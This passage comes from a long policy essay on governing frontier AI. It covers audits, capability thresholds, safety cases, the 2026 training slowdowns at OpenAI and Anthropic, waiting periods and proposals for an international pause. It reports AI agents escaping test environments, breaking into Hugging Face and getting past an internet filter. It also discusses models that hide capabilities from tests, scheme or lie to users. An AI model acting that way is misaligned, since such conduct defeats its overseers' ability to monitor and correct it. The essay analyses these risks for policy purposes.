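Financial auditors have spent decades reading companies' confidential information and publishing opinions about those companies, so this kind of outside oversight can work. But auditors have also failed badly, as when they did not prevent the accounting scandals that brought down Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' reliance on a few large clients for most of their revenue. In other settings, rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides about 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few frontier AI developers that a firm auditing only them could hardly keep each one below that limit.

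After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the firms that audit public companies. It sets standards, inspects audits and can discipline firms that do poor work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Assessment organisations have already begun setting standards through the AI Evaluator Forum. The first requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the results.

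The industry is also planning a standards body, SAFA. Common standards would make it harder for a developer to find a lenient auditor, and the companies have the technical knowledge needed to write them. But developers that write the standards can also make them easy to meet. SAFA would be more credible if people outside the industry could approve or reject its standards, and if a separate body inspected the audits.

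Financial auditors can also ask a bank whether the money in a company's accounts is there. AI auditors have few outside records of that kind, and better institutions can't easily create them. A cloud provider's bills might show how much computing power Larkspur used, but no third party has a record of what Larkspur's model is inclined to do.

### Testing is still immature

An auditor with complete access and no conflicts of interest would still depend on tests that nobody fully trusts. Even if the model does not recognise the test or hide what it can do, the auditor may fail to find the instructions that bring out a dangerous ability. More access would also not have solved the problem Greenblatt described after the Hugging Face investigation: researchers lacked good ways to understand and oversee what AI systems are doing when many of them work together.

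Auditors tend to publish cautious conclusions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. This helps people choose between the models but does little to reassure anyone who thinks the older ones were already too risky.

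The public may read more into such a result than the auditor meant. Accountants call this the expectations gap. Many people believe a financial audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. An AI audit can show that a developer ran the tests it said it ran, that its safeguards worked against the attacks the auditor tried, and that staff followed the rules in the cases examined. It can't yet show that a model is safe, because nobody knows which tests would prove that. A government also can't learn from an audit how much of the remaining risk the public should accept.

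## Slowing development at set points

If an audit finds that nobody knows enough about a model to call it safe, someone has to decide whether to continue developing it. Developers and governments can settle part of that question in advance by choosing points at which development slows down, such as when the model gains a dangerous ability, when there is no argument that continuing is safe, when a training run ends, or when an accident happens.

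### Capability thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold is the "if" in an if-then commitment. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in hacking if it removes the main obstacles to large attacks, for example by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

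GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the upper level. On 7 August 2026, before its release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical in hacking, and stopped any internal work on it that did not meet tighter controls. *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

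So the threshold changed how OpenAI handled Astra but did not keep it off the market. That is how a threshold should work if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. A threshold also protects people only once the developer notices that a model has crossed it, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, weeks before the company said that any of its models might be Critical.

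Developers or governments can partly address this problem by requiring a safety case before work continues past the threshold. Suppose a developer finds halfway through a training run that its model can break into well-protected networks. The developer can no longer argue that the model is harmless, so it would have to argue that the model cannot get out of its test environment, that a monitor would catch an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each claim needs evidence, and someone should try hard to disprove it. If a reviewer had checked before July whether OpenAI's test environment was isolated, they might have found the way out before the agents did.

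In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that frontier developers should agree on shared safety standards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that these would include attacking a model's safety case before the model is first used. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. If he is right, safety cases will be hardest to write for the models that most need them, and a developer that follows such standards honestly will sometimes have to stop.

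### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

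Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument is coherent, but it makes the commitment to pause weakest when competition is tightest. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for pausing may seldom be met.

Companies need some freedom to revise these policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared early if-then commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and keeps improving. He thought critics should look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions those frameworks leave open. That approach works for a badly chosen test or a vague definition, but it is less suited to the promise to stop,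 because other people can rely on that promise only if the company will keep it when stopping would hurt its business.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Both companies did slow down later that year, without any law requiring it.

| Slowdown | What stopped | What went on | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller runs; preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own staff |
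| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests with outside firms; riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Other training; the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 in September | Anthropic's own staff, and perhaps METR |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Work on less capable models | OpenAI's own staff |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Smaller experiments; sales of existing models | Anthropic's own staff, and perhaps METR |

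The August halts followed the summer's break-ins. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, gave security and alignment as the reasons. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped the kind of outside hacking test that had gone wrong and suspended the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

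OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. It would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which only OpenAI could decide. The company later said, without giving a figure, that the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

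Anthropic's delay of pretraining was different because, according to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted it. The company had raised the standard of security and alignment it required before training its next generation of models, and did not yet meet it. Mathur reports that during the delay the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also began replacing outside software with its own and, before adopting major new training techniques, checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor. The number of issues means little without information about their severity, and Amodei says it is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

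The delay was narrower than headlines about a pause suggested. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei accepts will make up some of the lost time but by no means all. Anthropic also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and the general release of some new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Holding back internal use matters more for loss of control, because internal use is when a powerful agent first gets access to the company's systems.

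### A wait before a model helps build its successor

On 30 November Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment, says the period may get longer, and wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

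The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement. If each model does the research for the next one faster than the last model could, the time between generations shrinks. Suppose the first new generation takes 120 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With a wait of w days after each, ten generations take

120 + 60 + 30 + … + 10w ≈ 240 + 10w days

With no wait, that is about 240 days. A 14-day wait makes it about 380, and a 60-day wait about 840.

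The wait also limits how many generations can be developed in a year. Without a wait, each generation takes less time than the last, and in theory there is no limit to how many fit into those 240 days. A 14-day wait after each generation allows at most 26 a year, however fast the research becomes, and a 60-day wait allows at most six.

The calculation assumes that research times halve, that nothing else slows the process, and that every wait stops all progress towards the next model. The halving cannot continue for long unless training changes, because the tenth generation would take less than six hours and pretraining now takes weeks or months. If chips or training time set a minimum time for each generation, the process without waits would take much longer than 240 days, and adding them would lengthen it by a smaller proportion.

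The assumption that waits stop all progress is even more doubtful, because Anthropic's rule restricts only the newest model. Older models and people can keep working on the next model during a wait. In the example, the first new model is ready on day 120. During its 14-day wait, its predecessor completes 14 of the 120 days of work needed for the next generation. The new model then does the rest at twice the speed, in 53 days, so the second model arrives on day 187 instead of day 194. The time saved grows with each generation, because the older models also get faster and the waits begin to overlap.

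| Wait after each model | Ten generations if all work stops | Ten generations if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 days | 240 days |
| 14 days | 380 days | About 300 days |
| 60 days | 840 days | About 440 days |
| 90 days | 1,140 days | About 520 days |

A 60-day wait would therefore add about 200 days in this example, rather than 600. Legislators could close the gap by barring developers from starting to train the next frontier model until the wait for the previous one has ended. That rule would be stricter than Anthropic's and easier to check, because a large training run is more visible than the use of a model in research.

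How urgent this is depends on how far the process has gone. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the finding covers only well-specified tasks, and the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, adds that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, not from AI working alone. A one-off doubling of speed is a much smaller change than halving development time with every generation. Amodei argues that models cannot yet build their successors without people but may be able to soon.

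A waiting period is useful only if someone uses the time. Two weeks is twice as long as the British testing institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its launch, and 60 days would let testers follow up a strange result. But the wait under Anthropic's rule ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has finished testing. Under a threshold with a safety case, the wait ends when the developer has shown that the system is safe enough. A law could require both a minimum wait and a safety case.

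### From the employees' letter to Amodei's proposals

Employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down before their chief executives did. In a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group). Their request was cautious, as they asked for the ability to slow down but left open when anyone should use it. The AI Futures Project suggests that pacing could begin with regulation in one country.

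The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, agreed with only part of the letter. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan say there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they recommend preparations that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never appears, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

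Fist and Khan's version of pacing would redirect work instead of slowing all of it. The government's testing centre would help set thresholds for when automated research becomes too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety, to society's defences, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. This would cost a company less than standing idle, and Fist and Khan want the plan to keep AI companies commercially viable. The plan would work poorly if the safest-looking research also made models more capable, a problem the 14-day rule shares.

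Amodei went further in his first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He said he had hardened his position because AI had begun to help build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable system might do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months misaligned agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment.

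The essay proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, then common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and finally an agreement that included China. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the international part as a deal to ban certain dangerous uses, test models before release and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

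Amodei's November essay turned the second step into proposals for US law. In addition to the waiting period, he proposed that a government agency set capability thresholds for companies at or near the frontier and have the power to block a model that crossed a threshold without matching safeguards. By then he no longer considered voluntary measures sufficient, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". According to Tech Trenches, *Part 2* names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

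### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

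OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over N tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.70 means about 50%.

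Pachocki disclosed scores for several OpenAI models. GPT-3.5, which ran the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer mathematical questions that had been open for years. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

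The best argument for a general measure is that a test for one ability, such as hacking, cannot detect a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test. A limit at 0.70 on the general measure, for instance, would make developers stop and look for new abilities before going further.

But perplexity measures only one stage of development. A developer can make a finished base model much better at hacking through reinforcement learning, or by giving it tools, and a limit on pretraining scores would not apply. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test text and on how each company's software divides it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this problem, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says Pachocki acknowledges it. An outside body with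 access to every company's model could solve much of the problem by running them all on the same secret text and scoring by the character.

OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Diario TI contrasts the basis for decisions in the two plans, which is law in Amodei's and an agreement between laboratories in OpenAI's. The plans are more alike in substance, since both require proof of better safety before a developer passes a threshold, and Amodei has welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale.

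### Delays that nobody outside can check

Tech Trenches objects to Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough for training to begin.

Some outside evidence supports the claim that the delay is real. In its prospectus for a stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights better. Companies face legal penalties for false statements to investors, and even the newsletter's author believes that something in the schedule changed. But the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November, because a run that was going to be late for ordinary technical reasons would look the same.

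Embedded evaluators could check future delays quite easily. A company could give them its training schedule in advance, along with records of how it uses its chips, and they could report whether a large run had started early. METR's team at Anthropic already has much of the necessary access. Companies would have to agree to let evaluators publish their findings, since private findings would not help anyone outside the company.

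The 14-day rule is harder to verify, because Anthropic decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches says the essay allows that an evaluator could judge this distinction, but that it does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. The distinction is also unclear. Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments to make its models better aligned, but a better environment can also make the next model more capable, and an engineer could honestly describe such work as exempt. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and so trigger the wait.

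A narrower exemption would help. The rule could allow work that tests or secures the new model, and forbid anything that feeds into training the next one, whatever its purpose. This would delay some useful alignment research by a few weeks, but an evaluator could check compliance from records of what went into the next training run.

Agreements between countries need stronger checks. Fist and Khan describe chips that report what kind of code they are running, spot checks on computations, and power meters that reveal what a data centre is doing. None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Fist and Khan warn that without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because a pause is easier to check than a precise limit.

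### Rivals and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. If Larkspur leads by three months and delays a model by six weeks, it loses about half its lead. If it repeats the delay with the next model, it has no lead left, and its caution no longer affects what the best available model is like. OpenAI makes this complaint about its September pause, saying it does not know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

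A law that bound every US developer would solve that problem within the US but not with China. Mathur reports that Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind US ones. Three 60-day waits could use up a six-month lead if each delayed the next US model by the full 60 days and Chinese developers did not wait. But Chinese developers might also slow down, because some of their progress comes from copying US models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that the US lead is more secure than Amodei thinks, especially against the possibility that China would catch up and then push the frontier much further. Amodei proposes combining pacing with limits on chip exports and better protection against theft, which would slow China too. A deal would be harder to reach if Chinese officials saw these controls as an attempt to hold their country back.

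Rival companies could try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised this idea at a staff meeting. US antitrust law is an obstacle because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by leading companies to delay better products looks like one. Good intentions may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it said such bidding would endanger public safety. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

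Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself, as both companies did in 2026, or from publishing its safety standards. It also doesn't prevent Congress from requiring the same delay of every company. Antitrust law is therefore a serious objection to OpenAI's plan, which relies on an agreement between companies, but a weak objection to a waiting period set by statute.

### Commercial motives

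Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after raising about $81 billion. Amodei's essay appeared eleven days later, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches says the company's warnings tend to come close to a product launch or a financing event, and notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on schedule ten days before the listing. The newsletter also points out that an index provider was adding Anthropic's shares on the day the essay appeared, which forces some funds to buy them, so nobody can tell how much the essay contributed to the rise.

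The pattern is weak evidence, because the company launches products and raises money so often that almost anything it publishes will appear close to one or the other. Anthropic's lobbying is stronger evidence. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws.

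The November essay proposes much more, including letting an agency set thresholds and letting states go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have drafted the October bill to fit what it thought Congress would pass. A worthwhile rule can also benefit the company that proposes it. The waiting period would cost Anthropic money, but it would cost a smaller developer trying to reach the frontier a larger share of its funds. Legislators can reduce that advantage by requiring the wait only for models that surpass the best existing ones, so that a company still catching up would not have to wait.

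## The case that only a pause is enough

Someone can support audits, licences and waiting periods and still think that together they miss the main danger. That danger is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The argument for a pause has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people.
2. Tests cannot establish that such a system is safe, because it may recognise them.
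3. The first serious failure could be final.
4. Companies in a race will not stop themselves.

If all four are true, adding safeguards while development continues leaves the main risk in place, and people have to stop development before anyone builds such a system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument most bluntly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have drafted a treaty to stop development. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes the book's claim but argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty,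 because governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents and other risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Estimates like that 10% are guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, so the case depends more on its premises than on the number.

### How well the premises hold up

Engineers cannot write a goal into a model's weights, so they can only train the model and observe what it does. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems than aligning a superintelligence. Users can still prompt current models into breaking their restrictions, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, describes giving advanced systems goals compatible with human survival as "something the field does not know how to do".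 MIRI began with technical alignment research and shifted towards policy from 2023.

This is hard to dispute as a description of the present. OpenAI's chief scientist expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve. But researchers may learn how to align such a system before anyone can build one. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate in which Nora Belrose argued that developers' success in making language models behave was a sign that alignment was going well. Others replied that the same training could produce a system that behaves well only towards people with power over it. If they are right, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how stronger ones will behave.

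The premise about tests follows from that reply. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a misaligned model aware of its situation might hide its aims until it no longer had to, so its developers would never see the fault they needed to fix. Developers have other evidence, such as a model's internal computations, and they can try to contain a model they do not trust. Containment may work for the next few generations of models, but few people on either side expect it to hold a superintelligence.

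Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted wars and even engineered epidemics. But nobody could correct the mistake of building a system able to take power permanently. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that smaller failures will come first, though they do not refute this argument, since those agents were far too weak to take power. If progress is gradual, some model will eventually be able to do enormous damage but not to take power, and its failure would be a warning nobody could miss. If AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, developers might have such a model for only a few weeks before they had a stronger one.

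The companies' record in 2026 mostly supports the premise about racing. They slowed down for weeks at a time, but none stopped for long, and Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. This shows that a rule has to bind every company, but the rule could be a speed limit or a threshold rather than a pause.

The premises therefore make a good case against building superintelligence with present methods, but they don't establish when to stop. A government could let companies continue up to a limit well short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues answer that the limit has to be low because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. They add that waiting makes enforcement harder, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones.

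### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

A fixed-term pause ends on a set date, while a conditional pause ends when stated conditions are met. An indefinite ban lasts until governments repeal it.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) is the best-known request for a fixed-term pause. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose it if the companies would not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but the leading companies went on to train much stronger models.

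Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he refused to sign because the letter was "asking for too little". That autumn, people worried about AI risk held a debate about pausing. The organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month stop, although several participants had signed the letter. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway. The signatories had also asked for outside audits, legal liability and tracking of large computing clusters. Legislators now debate all of these, though nobody can show how much the letter contributed.

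Later proposals mostly replaced the date with a condition. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. By August 2026 the Statement had more than 134,000 signatures. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

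The Statement's signatories disagree about whether it calls for a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings are possible because the Statement does not specify who would decide when its conditions are met. If scientists agreed on a safe method in five years, the prohibition would work like a strict safety rule, but if they never agreed, it would be permanent.

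The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would forbid training a general system using more than 10^25 operations, or one likely to exceed GPT-4, unless its makers could guarantee its safety. It accepts that alignment may be impossible, and holds that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* instead proposes letting development continue until government safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable, and pausing then. This is close to an if-then commitment by governments, and it depends on the institutes recognising the danger in time.

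### What enforcement would need

MIRI's draft treaty shows what a serious pause would involve. The United States and China would lead it, because they have most of the leading developers and could press other countries to join. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Larkspur's model, at 3 × 10^26, would be 300 times the limit, and even some fairly small recent models would exceed it. People could keep using existing models.

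To enforce the limit, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would get physical access to the data centres and check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

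A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, the time 16 of them need to reach the forbidden scale is

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

A cheat with one hidden cluster would therefore make slow progress. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. After five more years at that rate, the factor would be 3^5, or 243, and the same cluster could do the job in three days.

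For this reason the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them. PauseAI would eventually go further and limit the publication of new algorithms and perhaps advances in computer hardware, which would affect far more people than AI developers.

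The treaty could fail in several ways. A government could run a secret project, or openly withdraw and start training with the chips still in its monitored data centres. A single invention could make hidden clusters much more dangerous by reducing the computing power needed. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced it about sevenfold. An approach unlike today's might need few chips. The draft relies first on diplomacy and sanctions to counter open violations, and then on whatever other means countries have to disrupt the work. Yudkowsky has said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which would risk the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

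Past treaties give both sides some support. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe argued that countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, and David Manheim replied that treaties had still limited how many did. Manheim left the debate thinking a full moratorium would be harder than he had believed. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign their treaty, and suggest starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The White House has agreed with China on a hotline for AI incidents, which is a small step of that kind, and Amodei welcomes it.

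### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for delay that would allow more development than MIRI's. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China could postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. It also sketches four alternatives, which TIMEWELL lists as sabotaging China, using some of the American lead for safety, racing at full speed, and halting indefinitely.

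Scott Alexander, who helped write part of the plan, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment in secured data centres. Development goes further only when people trust the results, which might take longer than the scenario assumes.

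Plan A is thus a period of pacing followed by a conditional pause. It differs from MIRI's treaty mainly over whether to build AI systems that can do AI research. MIRI would stop before that point because such systems might be misaligned, and because the ones capable enough to solve alignment would be the most dangerous. The AI Futures Project would build them but treat them as possible enemies, and have people and other companies' models watch them. Automated researchers could still produce convincing but mistaken work that nobody can check, which is the problem Bowkis and colleagues identified.

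The authors estimate that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would probably need more than a decade to become decisive, and AI Futures Project puts such a project's chance of success below 10%. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, which is cheap if the methods work, though they are still immature.

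Negotiating a deal may be harder than solving its engineering problems. China would get access to American research and time to catch up, and Alexander thinks a deal on these terms would appeal to China. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions the United States is most likely to refuse, and that China would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. The United States would have a reason to accept the concessions only if it feared losing control of its own AI more than it feared an equal rival.

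The authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Rivals and stored computing power

Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would give the lead to less careful people. Researchers who cared least about safety would move to countries that had not joined, or work for hidden laboratories, and those countries would invest heavily while they had the chance. Scher and colleagues largely agree about a national pause. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they argue that the pause has to be global. Kokotajlo is more willing to have the United States pause first, because Chinese developers build on American progress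 and would slow down too. The United States could therefore lose less by going first, but a long American pause would still need China to join.

A pause could also end with a dangerous jump. Chip factories might keep producing faster chips while training stopped, creating what researchers call a compute overhang, computing power that companies could use all at once when the pause ended. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year. The first run after a six-month pause could then be about 1.4 times as large as one at the start of the pause, and the first run after a five-year pause could be 32 times as large. Without a pause, companies would also reach 32 times in five years, but they could learn from the models they trained along the way.

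The objection is strong against a short pause that leaves the chip industry alone. Advocates of longer pauses would deal with the chips directly. Under MIRI's treaty, governments would track new chips and keep the training limit in place until alignment research had a record of success. Kokotajlo wants the extra computing power to be easy to destroy if the deal breaks down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes switches that would let each country disable the other's new data centres. The countries could also build them on neutral ground, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war. These measures would answer the objection if governments kept to them, but a government about to break a treaty may also try to protect its data centres.

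### Research, lost benefits and concentrated power

Alignment researchers learn much from experiments on advanced models. Belrose argued that theories written before such models existed had led the field into dead ends, though Daniel Filan replied that some of the early ideas had proved right. If new models are essential, the best time to stop is just before they become dangerous, when researchers have the most useful ones to study. Astral Codex Ten calls this a surgical pause, but nobody may know when that moment has come. Even without new models, researchers would have plenty to do during a pause, because existing models still deceive their users and nobody fully understands how they work. This argument is convincing for the first few years of a pause but less so for a pause of several decades, when researchers might need to test their methods on stronger models.

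Delay would also cost lives if advanced AI would otherwise cure diseases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would save 10 million lives a year and that a pause postponed this by ten years, at a cost of 100 million lives. About 8 billion people are alive today, so the pause would save more of them than it cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than

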